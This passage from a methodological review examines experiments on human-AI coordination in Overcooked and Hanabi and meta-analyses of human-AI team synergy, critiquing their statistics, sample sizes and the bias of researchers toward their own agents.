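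Differences between the participants are harder to assess because the DeepMind paper does not report its participants' gaming experience. Both teams recruited on Prolific, and about half of the 2024 participants described themselves as Overcooked novices. No study has properly tested any of these explanations, which would require varying the number of human games while keeping the layout, the learning algorithm and the training time fixed.

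### When people do the adapting

An agent's score with people also depends on how quickly they work out what it is doing. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested an agent called COLE, which focuses its training on partners it works poorly with. The analysis covered 130 university students, who each played one game per layout with COLE and one with a rival agent (self-play, population-based training, fictitious co-play or MEP).

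COLE scored best on three of the five layouts and about as well as most of its rivals in Cramped Room. In Coordination Ring, MEP did slightly better. Li and colleagues examined the games and found that MEP always went round the loop counterclockwise, and people soon learned to adapt to it. COLE varied its route according to the situation, which led to more conflicts. Students also rated MEP slightly higher on this layout for teamwork, contribution and clarity of intention.

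Li and colleagues attribute these ratings to misconceptions caused by MEP's predictability. But if people understand a partner better and score higher with it, its predictability is an advantage, at least in that kitchen. A fixed route may still fail with a partner who can't adapt. MEP did worse than COLE with a human proxy, which fits the 2019 team's guess that rigid habits lower scores with proxies more than with people, who work around them.

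Learning of this kind affects all of these studies. Liang and colleagues found that scores rose as participants played more games, but did not report whether the ranking of the agents changed. A ranking based on one minute with each agent shows which agent is easiest to work with immediately. An agent with an awkward but consistent habit might rank higher after an hour, and people who use an AI system at work will spend far longer with it.

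### A claim to surpass human-level play

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, introduced CoMeDi and tested it with 25 people on Prolific. Each person played two 40-second games with each of four agents, first in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring. In Coordination Ring, people delivered an average of 3.68 soups per game with CoMeDi and 2.08 with a self-play agent. A version of CoMeDi without its protection against sabotage averaged 2.48. CoMeDi's lead over each of the other agents was significant (p < .001) in a paired test, which is appropriate because the same people played with every agent.

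According to the abstract, CoMeDi also surpassed human-level performance. For this comparison, eight other people played in person with one human expert, and these pairs averaged 3.25 soups in Coordination Ring. The difference from CoMeDi was 0.43 soups per game (p = .045).

The same expert partnered all eight people, so the result applies only to that expert. Another expert might have averaged 3 or 4 soups, and the p-value doesn't account for that variation. The two groups also came from different places and played under different conditions. One difference should have helped the expert, since the eight people had already practised with all the AI agents.

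In Cramped Room, CoMeDi beat the expert by a wider margin (p < .0001), but so did the version without protection against sabotage (p < .01), so the expert's score seems to have been fairly easy to beat. Sarkar and colleagues have good evidence that people did better with CoMeDi than with the other three agents, but very little about how it compares with expert humans in general. None of the four agents used human data, so the study also doesn't help settle whether training on such data improves performance.

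### The team's own agent usually wins

In a 2026 study, Kang and colleagues trained an agent with partners that lose points for entering certain states, which forces the partners to find different ways of doing the task. When 40 people played with the agents, this one scored highest on all five layouts. In another 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with varied partners in many kitchens, and it came first with people on both layouts they tested. The table compares the designs of six studies and gives the number of games each person played with each agent.

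| Study | People | Games per agent | Overcooked experience | Order | How the analysis treated scores | Who built the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* | 114 | About 4, one minute each | Not reported | Random | By game, with a term for each person | Same team |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 25 | 4, 40 seconds each | Varied | Random for agents, fixed for layouts | Paired by person, except against the expert | Same team |
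| Li and colleagues | 130 | 5, one minute each | 54% had never played | Random for agents, fixed for layouts | Averages only | Same team on 3 of 5 layouts |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | Apparently 1 per layout, one minute | About half novices | Random | Unclear, apparently many scores per person | Same team |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | One-minute games | Varied | Counterbalanced | Paired for collisions and ratings | Same team |
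| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 1, 200 steps | Self-rated from 1 to 5 | Random | As if each agent had different players | Same team |

In every study, the researchers' own agent came first overall. This may partly reflect progress, since each group set out to improve on earlier methods. But researchers also know their own method best and have more reason to keep adjusting it. Kang and colleagues tuned their agent's settings for each environment but followed the official implementations for the rival methods. Liang and colleagues include an earlier set of human results, labelled outdated, in which one version of their agent scored only 34 on the harder layout. They diagnosed the problem and changed the training, which was reasonable, but the rival methods did not get the same attention.

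A study's result also depends on which rival agents it tests. Zhang and colleagues compared their agent with five others, but not with E3T, which had scored highest with people in the 2025 study by Jha and colleagues. That study is the only recent one in which a team reported that a rival's agent outscored its own. None of the five agents Zhang and colleagues chose was trained on human data, so their result does not resolve the disagreement between the 2021 and 2024 findings.

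Agents with the same name may differ between papers. The DeepMind team trained its fictitious co-play agent for a billion steps, while Liang and colleagues trained theirs for 100 million and Kang and colleagues for 30 million. If fictitious co-play performs poorly in a later paper, the cause may be the method, the shorter training or the new code.

Zhang and colleagues compared scores with Welch's t-test, which is meant for separate groups, even though the same people played with every agent. If people's scores with two agents correlate at 0.5, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large as it should be. This makes real differences harder to detect, so it gives no reason to doubt the significant ones. A bigger limitation is that each game lasted half as many steps as a game in the 2019 study, so a score depends on only a few soups.

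These studies also have strengths, above all that they tested agents with real people. All six randomised or counterbalanced the order of the agents, so practice should not have favoured any of them systematically. Liang and colleagues drew agents from five training runs per method, as did Kang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues drew them from eight. Kang and colleagues also hid from participants which method had produced the agent they were playing with.

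### Which rankings recur

Comparisons are most trustworthy when the researchers had no stake in the result, or had a stake in the opposite one. The human-data agent's advantage over self-play meets this standard because the DeepMind team found it while trying to beat the human-data agent. Carroll and colleagues, who built the original agent, had found the same advantage earlier. Several laboratories have also found that agents trained with varied artificial partners do better with people than self-play agents do.

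The evidence for ranking MEP above fictitious co-play is weaker. Two teams that built neither method tested both with people. Liang and colleagues found that MEP scored far higher on both of their layouts. Li and colleagues asked students which agent they preferred, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means a strong preference for COLE. The average was 0.85 against fictitious co-play and 0.68 against MEP, so MEP came closer to COLE, although different students rated the two. But when Kang and colleagues measured cross-play, which pairs agents with AI partners, fictitious co-play scored higher than MEP on all four layouts in their main results. Either testing with AI partners gives a different ranking from testing with people, or the teams' versions of the two methods differ.

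Studies disagree on whether agents trained on human data do better than agents trained with varied artificial partners. The DeepMind team found in favour of fictitious co-play, an artificial-partner method it had invented. Liang and colleagues had invented neither of the agents they compared, which makes their result somewhat more credible in that respect, but they gave the human-data agent more practice. It is reasonable to expect an agent trained on human data to beat one trained with a small or poorly trained artificial population, and to lose to one trained with a large and varied population when human recordings are scarce.

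None of the later studies reran the 2021 comparison with the original agents and new participants, and none mentions anyone who has. The closest thing to a replication is the DeepMind team's repeat of the 2019 comparison between human data and self-play, which used new agents and a rebuilt version of the game. A direct replication of the 2021 result would be cheap by the standards of human-AI research. The DeepMind sessions lasted about half an hour and cost around $11 per person, or roughly $1,200 for all 114 participants. The replication would also need the original trained agents. If another team retrained them and got a different result, it would be unclear whether the new participants or the new agents caused the difference.

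## Hanabi: a small study and its larger successor

The Overcooked studies rank AI partners mainly by how many soups a pair delivers. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, also wanted to know whether people like playing with high-scoring partners. They used the cooperative card game Hanabi, first with 29 people and two AI agents, and four years later with 241 people and eight agents.

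In the two-player version, the players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, each running from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they can see their partner's hand but not their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint, which identifies every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. The pair starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint and gets one back by discarding a card or completing a stack. Three wrong plays end the game. The score is the number of cards stacked correctly, up to 25.

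Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. Two friends might agree that a hint about a single card means "play it now". AI agents develop such conventions too, and theirs can be much stranger. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) mentions agents that use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card. A person would need to watch such an agent for a long time to work this out.

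Siu and colleagues collected published scores for Hanabi agents before running their own experiment. The table shows four of them.

| Agent | Type | With itself | With other AI agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | Learned | 24.0 | 3.0 | Not tested |
| SAD+AUX | Learned | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | Learned | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI | Rule-based | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

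SAD+AUX and Other-Play were only 1.4 points apart with AI partners but 6.6 points apart with people. Intentional AI, whose programmers wrote its rules to suit human players, did about as well with people as Other-Play, though it scored half as much as Other-Play when each agent played with itself. These scores come from different experiments with different conditions, and Other-Play's 15.8 came from a small group of people who each played one game with it, using only two deck arrangements. Still, the gaps are large enough to show that scores with AI partners predict scores with people poorly, as in Overcooked.

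*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that even human pairs on a popular Hanabi website average only 17 points out of 25. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) points out that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, so that average may not be a fair measure of human skill.

### Twenty-nine people and two agents

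Siu and colleagues chose two agents for their experiment. Other-Play had the best published score of any learned agent with unfamiliar AI partners, and SmartBot had the best score of any rule-based agent when playing with itself. Other-Play's training method shuffles the colours for one of the partners, so that the pair can't give red or blue a private meaning. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more, because its designers had built it for unfamiliar partners.

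Each participant played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. They did not know which agent was which, and the researchers counterbalanced the order. Participants rated the agent and the team after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

The scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = .709), but in the final survey people significantly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood. Answers to the eighth question, about mental workload, did not clearly differ. Some participants reported a low workload with Other-Play because they had become frustrated and stopped trying to cooperate with it.

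Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, the highest score anyone achieved with it. Over three games, they totaled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35, respectively, with SmartBot. All three still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news article about the study says that all 29 participants preferred the rule-based agent. The paper supports a strong average preference but doesn't say it was unanimous. The article also quotes the researchers on what participants disliked. One person found SmartBot "dumb but workable", while another said Other-Play's bad moves had given them a headache.

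### Were the scores really similar?

Siu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of team scored similarly, but their test only failed to detect a difference. With 29 people, it could have missed a fairly large one.

The paper gives enough information to estimate how large a difference the study could have missed. One person's three-game totals with the two agents differed by 57 points, four more people's differed by at least 28, and another five's by at least 17. Even if the other 19 people had scored exactly the same with both agents, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would extend about 2 points per game on either side. The true interval must be wider, because those 19 people surely did not all tie. The data are therefore compatible with either agent having an advantage of 2 points per game, which is meaningful in a game where human pairs average 17.

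The preference for SmartBot is much better established than the tie in scores. Participants favored SmartBot so consistently that 29 of them were enough to detect the preference. However, the experiment included only one rule-based agent, SmartBot, and one learned agent, a version of Other-Play, so it could not show that people prefer rule-based agents to learned ones in general.

### Experts disliked the learned agent more

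Siu and colleagues classed 19 participants as experts and 10 as novices, based on how strongly they agreed that they were experienced in Hanabi. Anyone who answered 5 or lower on a seven-point scale counted as a novice, so the novices could include people who mildly agreed. The two groups rated SmartBot similarly. Experts rated Other-Play lower than novices did on all five statements that the researchers compared, which covered teamwork, comfort, how well the team was playing, and how well the person and the agent understood each other.

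The paper reports these differences as t-tests with 85 degrees of freedom, based on 87 ratings, three from each of 29 people. The tests therefore treated each rating as if it came from a different person, much as the 2019 Overcooked analysis did with games. The most pessimistic correction assumes that each person gave the same answer all three times, which reduces the effective sample size to 29. The t-value for "the team is playing well" then falls from 3.55 to 2.05, right at the edge of significance. The other four differences remain significant, with p-values of about .007 or less. The finding holds under this correction, but it depends on ten novices and on people's own assessment of their skill.

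Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. As support, they point out that experience correlated significantly with score in games with SmartBot (r = .25) but not in games with Other-Play (r = .19). The explanation may be right, but the scores don't provide evidence for it, because the difference between the two correlations is not significant (p is about .7). The paper's p-value of .0023 for SmartBot also looks like an error, since a correlation of .25 across 87 games gives about .02.

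### Two hundred and forty-one people and eight agents

In the larger study, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) looked for measurable properties of AI agents that predict whether people will like them. If such properties exist, developers could screen or train agents for them without recruiting people every time. Before involving any people, the researchers measured eight agents, including one that played at random. Some measures came from scores with AI partners, and others from information theory and game theory. They then had 241 people play four games with each of two agents, and discarded the first game with each agent.

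Both studies suggest that people's opinion of a partner depends mostly on something other than the team's final score. In the larger study, leaving out the random agent, the correlation between score and how people rated their partner was only 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. In the 2021 study, the correlation between score and agreement that the team was playing well was 0.28.

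The true correlation between score and liking is probably somewhat higher than 0.20. A Hanabi score depends partly on the order of the deck, and three games are too few for the luck to average out. If luck and other noise made up half of the variation in three-game averages, a correlation of 0.28 between liking and a pair's underlying performance would appear as 0.20. Even a correlation of 0.28 would leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained.

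The larger study also showed that participants preferred some learned agents to rule-based ones. This is consistent with the 2021 data, which covered a single learned agent, but it contradicts the broader conclusion many readers drew from them, that people dislike learned agents and always prefer rule-based partners.

The new ratings of the original pair are harder to interpret. Siu and colleagues describe the ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play as comparable and say that this supports their earlier study. But the main finding in 2021 was that people clearly preferred SmartBot. Comparable ratings match the earlier result for scores but not the one for preferences.

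The participants, the study design, or both may explain the difference, but neither explanation has been tested. In 2021 novices rated the two agents similarly and experts did not, so a sample with more novices should show a smaller gap. Everyone in 2021 also played with both agents and compared them directly, whereas in 2025 each person played with two of eight agents. If the researchers spread people evenly, about 60 rated each agent, and only about nine played with both SmartBot and Other-Play. Groups of that size could miss a moderate preference.

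### Eight agents are a small sample

Cross-play scores with unrelated AI agents did not predict people's ratings (r = 0.05, p = .34). If this is true in general, the easiest common test of a cooperative agent does not predict whether people will like it. But the experiment included too few agents to establish this.

Each agent has one average cross-play score, so everyone who played with SmartBot is paired with the same score, however different their ratings were. A graph of cross-play scores against average ratings would have eight points, or seven without the random agent. Recruiting 2,000 people instead of 241 would make the average ratings more precise but would not add any points.

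The reported p-value apparently treats every rating as an independent observation. A correlation that rounds to 0.05 gives p = .34 when the sample size is between about 300 and 460. That range exceeds the number of people but fits the roughly 420 ratings that would result from counting two per person and leaving out the random agent.

The design effect from the first section shows how much this matters, because ratings of the same agent resemble each other, just as games by the same person do. If 10% of the variation in ratings is between agents and 60 people rate each agent, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9, so the standard error should be about 2.6 times as large. The p-value for cross-play would rise from .34 to about .7.

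A higher p-value means that the data provide very little evidence for or against the conclusion that cross-play doesn't matter. Under the same assumption, the correlation between the seven agents' cross-play scores and their average ratings would be about 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.7 to 0.8. With an interval that wide, cross-play could be a good, useless or misleading predictor of how people rate an agent.

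Measures that did reach significance have the opposite problem. With about 420 supposedly independent ratings, any correlation above 0.1 counts as significant, whereas a correlation between averages for seven agents must exceed 0.75. In the example above, a property with no connection to people's preferences would pass the 0.1 threshold nearly half the time. Siu and colleagues examined several such properties, so some of the significant correlations could easily be due to which eight agents they happened to choose.

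This also affects the conclusion that team score predicts preferences less well than certain measures of an agent's behaviour. Scores vary from person to person, so the 241 participants provide information about them. Even if each person counted only once, a correlation of 0.20 would have a p-value of about .002. The behavioural measures, however, vary only between agents. They also have an advantage in the comparison, because averaging an agent's behaviour removes most of the noise, while a person's score comes from three games, each with its own shuffled deck.

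People gave lower ratings to agents that made dominated moves, such as discarding a card that the team could have played. This finding is more plausible than the statistics alone would make it, because participants in 2021 had complained about the same kind of behaviour, including an agent that ignored their hints. A good test would compare people's ratings of one agent with and without a filter that blocks such moves, like the one Siu and colleagues proposed in 2021. This would test the cause directly, without requiring dozens of different agents.

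### What a teamwork questionnaire measures

Neither study by Siu and colleagues included pairs of people, so their ratings have no human benchmark. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues provide one in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026). They developed two questionnaires and tested them on 94 students, who each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

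| What participants rated | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| The sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The partner's contribution and support | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Their own contribution and support | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The rule-based agent's cooperativity rating was surprisingly close to the human partner's, with a gap of 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 1.22 between the two agents. Its rating of 3.7 out of 6 might have looked mediocre without the human benchmark.

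Participants learned whether their partner had been a person or an AI after the games but before they filled in the questionnaires, so anyone with a low opinion of AI could have adjusted their answers. This may explain part of the small gap between people and the rule-based agent. It can't easily explain the large gap between the two agents, since participants learned that both were AI.

However, that gap is weak evidence about learned agents in general. The learned agent had trained by playing with the rule-based one, and Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) had found in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* that most agents trained this way play well only with the partners they trained with. Attig and colleagues expected people to find the learned agent a poor partner, which made it useful for checking whether the questionnaires could distinguish good partners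 from bad ones. They were not trying to find out which type of agent people prefer.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of self-report. Participants gave themselves nearly the same rating with every partner, even though they thought the team worked much worse with the learned agent. Hanabi forces players to cooperate, so their effort may really have stayed the same. Attig and colleagues also suspect that people tend to see themselves as cooperative. In games with the learned agent, those who rated their own contribution higher tended to rate the agent as less competent (r = −.36). An investigator who relied on such answers to explain a team's failure would mostly find participants blaming the AI.

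People who agree with one item on the cooperativity questionnaire tend to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of this consistency, was .92 or higher in all three Hanabi conditions). But consistency doesn't show that the items measure cooperation. Ratings of a human partner's cooperativity correlated at .84 with ratings of that partner's competence, so the questionnaire may largely measure a general impression that the partner was good. Attig and colleagues have not yet linked its results to task performance, and they name this as a next step. Until someone does, a high rating is evidence that people felt they were on a good team, and the studies by Siu and colleagues suggest that this feeling is only loosely related to the score.

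### Liking, scoring and learning

A person's opinion of an AI partner can matter even when it has little to do with the score, because people often choose whether to keep using a tool. Some of the 2021 participants had effectively stopped cooperating with Other-Play before their three games were over, which an evaluation that reports only scores would miss. Reporting only ratings can hide differences in performance, as the player with totals of 70 and 35 shows. In Overcooked, too, people rated agents trained in many kitchens above a rival that earned them higher scores. Ratings therefore can't replace measured performance in a safety claim about how well a team performs.

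Both quantities may also change with practice. In 2021, scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second (p = .009), even though everyone had already played a practice game and had changed partners in between. People were still learning when the experiment ended. In 2025, Siu and colleagues discarded the first game with each partner, which removes the most awkward part of the learning from the data, but there is no reason to think learning stops after one game.

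People who play Hanabi seriously agree on conventions before a game and discuss their mistakes afterwards. Participants could do neither with the agents, so they had to infer an agent's habits from its moves alone, within a few games, while also trying to score. Like the short Overcooked games, all three experiments show how people work with an unfamiliar partner, not how well they would work together after months of daily use.

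To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people over many sessions, report scores and ratings game by game, and explain the agent's conventions to some participants. Other-Play's results might improve the most, because its odd hints would become useful once a partner understood them, but the experts might also give up on it by the second session.

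## Does the team beat its better member? Two meta-analyses

The Overcooked and Hanabi experiments each cover one game and a handful of agents. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it can show whether a pattern holds across tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues have done two, a 2024 review and an automated update of it in October 2026. In both, people did better with AI than without it, but human-AI pairs did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

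### How pooling works

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as accuracy, minutes or quality ratings, so a meta-analyst first converts each result into an effect size, here Hedges' g. The pooled estimate is a weighted average:

pooled g = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²)

The standard error sᵢ measures the sampling error in experiment i and is smaller for larger experiments. τ² is the variance of the true effects across experiments. The larger τ² is, the more evenly the experiments are weighted. Suppose a small experiment finds g = 0.8 with a standard error of 0.3, and a large one finds g = 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. If both were measuring the same true effect, τ² would be zero, the large experiment would get nine times the weight, and the pooled estimate would be 0.26. With τ² = 0.40, the value in the 2024 analysis for the gain over unaided people, the two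 get nearly equal weight and the estimate is 0.47.

One experiment can also produce several effects, for example when researchers compare three versions of an AI with the same control group. Vaccaro and colleagues grouped effects by experiment and based their confidence intervals on the number of experiments. This avoids the error in several of the game studies, which counted repeated games by one person as independent.

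### The 2024 results

The 2024 review looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the pair. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and they contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Pairs outperformed people alone by g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but did worse than the better of the human and the AI by g = 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

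The table shows how the results varied with the task and with who was better at it.

| Experiments in which | Effects | Pair against people alone | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People were better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| The task was a decision | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| The task was to create something | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

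Both columns in the second row show the same comparison, and their figures differ only because they come from separate regressions. The gain of 0.19 on creation tasks was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly better than the loss on decision tasks.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI classified an image if its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's confidence, and otherwise passed the image to a person. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the edited summaries were slightly worse than those people wrote alone. Three experiments are too few to tell whether dividing the work helps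 in general.

Showing people an explanation of the AI's output, or its level of confidence, made no significant difference, but the experimental design did. The gain over unaided people was 0.74 when the same people worked with and without AI, and 0.52 when different people worked in each condition. Practice may account for some of this gap if people often worked alone first. In an earlier meta-analysis of AI advice with explanations, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) left out within-participant experiments for that reason and found a gain of 0.59.

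The pairs in the 2024 review did better than the AI alone by 0.30, although the confidence interval (−0.03 to 0.62) just includes zero. Always using the AI alone or always using people alone would not have beaten the pairs on average, so the negative synergy result is not a case for removing people. To do better than the pairs, an organisation would have to know whether the person or the AI was stronger at each task, which it can find out only by testing both.

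### The same question with newer AI

The 2026 update covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, whereas most of the systems in the 2024 review were older predictive models. It includes 1,955 effects from 451 experiments in 420 papers. Pairs outperformed unaided people by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). In the 54 experiments (171 effects) that also measured the AI alone, pairs scored 0.35 lower (0.18 to 0.52) than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

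This counts as a replication because Vaccaro and colleagues asked the same question of an almost entirely new set of studies. It also tests whether the pattern extends to a different kind of AI. But the same three researchers used the same definition of synergy and the same statistical model, so it is not an independent check of their methods. If that definition is misleading, it will bias both results in the same direction.

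In the 2024 review, average synergy rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues called a potential sign of progress. The −0.35 for newer studies suggests that the rise did not continue. This may not mean that people have become worse at working with AI. As AI improves, it is more often the stronger member of the pair, and pairs had already done badly when the AI was stronger. The difference between −0.23 and −0.35 could also easily be due to chance.

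The 54 experiments are only 12% of the total, and researchers did not choose at random whether to measure the AI alone. Measuring the AI alone is easier on tasks with a clear right answer than on open-ended work where the person has to supply the goals. The synergy estimate therefore covers a narrower set of tasks than the estimate of the gain over unaided people.

### What the averages hide

In both meta-analyses, results varied far more than sampling error can explain. The usual measure is I², the share of the variation between results that does not come from sampling error. For the gain over unaided people, I² was 93.8% in the 2024 meta-analysis and 92.9% in the 2026 one. For synergy, it was 97.7% and 93.8%.

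A high I² shows that the true effects differ, and their standard deviation, τ, measures by how much. In the 2024 meta-analysis, τ was 0.63 for the gain over unaided people and 1.09 for synergy. If the true effects are roughly normally distributed, 95% of comparable settings would have a synergy between about −2.4 and 1.9, and about 42% would have positive synergy. The raw data are consistent with this, since 140 of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy were positive. The same calculation for the gain over unaided people gives a range from −0.6 to 1.9, so AI would make people perform worse in about one setting in six. Schemmer and colleagues found a similar range, from −0.54 to 1.71.

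The average synergy therefore depends heavily on which experiments researchers chose to run. In the 2024 meta-analysis, about two thirds of the effects came from tasks at which the AI was better alone. If the two kinds of task had been equally common, the average synergy would have been about −0.04, or practically zero, based on the figures in the table. A hospital deciding whether to give its radiologists an AI tool would learn more from finding out whether the radiologists or the AI are better at the task than from either pooled average.

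### Small studies report larger gains

Egger's test checks whether less precise experiments show larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The test found this pattern for the gain over unaided people in both the 2024 meta-analysis (p = .002) and the 2026 one (p < .001). It was not significant for synergy in either.

The 2024 result allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. The effect rose by 1.96 for each unit of standard error, and a typical effect had a standard error of about 0.16. A very large experiment should therefore show a gain about 0.31 smaller than the typical one, which would halve the average from 0.64 to about 0.33. This probably overcorrects, because the standard error of g is calculated partly from g itself, so large effects look less precise even when no studies are missing. Small experiments may also differ from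 large ones in other ways, such as closer supervision. Another method, trim-and-fill, estimates how many studies are missing from the data, and in 2026 the estimate was zero. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't conclusive.

Research on AI in education shows how large the correction for publication bias can be. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (Bartoš and colleagues, 2026) combined 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses and found an average benefit of 0.196 after adjustment, about a third of the unadjusted figure. Some of the underlying studies are also poor. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that an audit of 14 meta-analyses on AI in education found one experiment that gave nursing students three hours of AI-assisted teaching a week, while the comparison group got no sessions at all.

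The 2026 update may have inherited some of these problems. Its search began partly with the studies in twelve earlier reviews, four of them about education. Lawson and colleagues examined one of those four, along with a review that has since been retracted. They concluded that most of the underlying studies did not properly match the ChatGPT and control conditions, according to Ben Williamson's summary in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. The update's eligibility rules require peer review but not comparable teaching for the control group. If the control group gets less teaching, the gain from AI looks larger.

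Missing studies are a less likely explanation for the negative synergy. Researchers and journals presumably favour results in which people and AI work well together, and leaving out the failures would raise the average.

### Papers read by AI agents

For the update, AI agents searched the literature, judged which papers qualified and copied out the numbers. They screened 15,495 records, read 2,403 papers in full and kept 420. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A second agent, built on another company's model, checked another 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size.

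Finding no errors in 30 papers is reassuring but not conclusive. If 5% of papers contained an error, a random sample of 30 would have none about one time in five. At that rate, about 21 of the 420 papers would have a wrong number. Random errors would mostly add noise, but some mistakes would consistently exaggerate effects. If an agent copied a standard error where it needed a standard deviation, an effect from groups of 50 people would come out about seven times too large, whether it was positive or negative.

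Errors of that size should stand out as outliers, so removing outliers is a useful check. Removing 49 of the 451 experiments reduced the gain over unaided people from 0.53 to 0.45. Removing 8 of the 54 experiments with an AI-alone score changed synergy from −0.35 to −0.20, which was still significant (p = .004). Both effects kept their direction, but the size of the loss in synergy depends a good deal on a few experiments.

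### Is the baseline too hard to beat?

The definition of synergy biases estimates of it downward. Researchers compare the human-AI team with whichever scored higher alone, the people or the AI. Both scores contain some error, and the higher one is more likely to have benefited from luck, so the baseline is too high on average.

If a person and an AI are equally good, and the error in the measured gap between them has a standard deviation of θ, the baseline will be too high by θ/√(2π), or about 0.4θ. The 2024 heterogeneity figures imply a typical standard error of about 0.17 for a synergy effect. If θ is also 0.17, the bias is 0.07, less than a third of the reported loss of 0.23.

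That is the worst case for this value of θ, because it assumes a tie in every experiment. When one side is clearly better, luck seldom changes which scores higher. If the true gaps between human and AI are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of s, the average bias is

0.4 × (√(s² + θ²) − s)

With s = 1, this is about 0.006. The real gaps were probably at least that spread out. In the experiments where the AI alone did better than people alone, it was ahead by about 1.3 standard deviations, based on the averages in the table.

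The standard error reflects differences between participants but leaves out luck in the choice of questions. An AI that is right 75% of the time could easily score from 60% to 90% on a particular set of 30. If individual people's scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the invented example in the first section, this luck adds an error of about 0.66 standard deviations. The average bias with s = 1 then rises to about 0.08. Even this is probably too high, because questions that happen to suit the AI also raise the pair's score when people follow its answers. Choosing the better of two baselines could therefore explain perhaps a third of the 2024 loss and a quarter of the 2026 one, but not all of either.

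The bias also makes positive results more convincing, because a pair has to overcome it. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managing stock with advice from a language model scored 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of the human-only and AI-only conditions. The researchers tested the difference by repeatedly resampling their participants and found p = .0001. This shows that the result would hold for other people, but the experiment used only three fixed patterns of demand, so the result might not hold for other stock problems.

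### Did people have a chance to learn?

Berger and colleagues object that the 2024 review mostly measured how beginners work with an unfamiliar AI. In a reanalysis first posted in December 2025, they coded whether participants in each condition learned the correct answer after making a decision, and combined this with the original coding of whether the AI explained its output. The table gives their estimates of synergy.

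| Condition | Effects | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Overall, the evidence that feedback matters was weak. The data were only 2.4 times as likely under models in which feedback made a difference as under models in which it didn't. For conditions with explanations, the ratio was 21, which is usually considered strong evidence. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether it was right. Without feedback, a confident explanation of a wrong answer may persuade them.

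The suggestion is plausible, but the 24 effects behind it come from very few studies, since only four of the ten papers with feedback also had conditions with explanations. The result would look the same if those four research teams happened to choose tasks that suited people. In the 2024 review, synergy differed by a full standard deviation depending on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The overall difference of 0.34 between studies with and without feedback could therefore arise if people were the stronger member in, say, 60% of the effects with feedback and 26% of the others. Berger and colleagues added the original moderators to their model one at a time, and the feedback effect kept the same direction in all 12 versions. That makes a single confounding factor less likely, but it can't rule out a combination.

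The counts also need checking. The supplement's figures for the individual feedback studies add up to 68 effects, not 98. The table lists 172 effects with explanations, but the 2024 review lists 142. Both differences are 30, so a single coding discrepancy may explain them.

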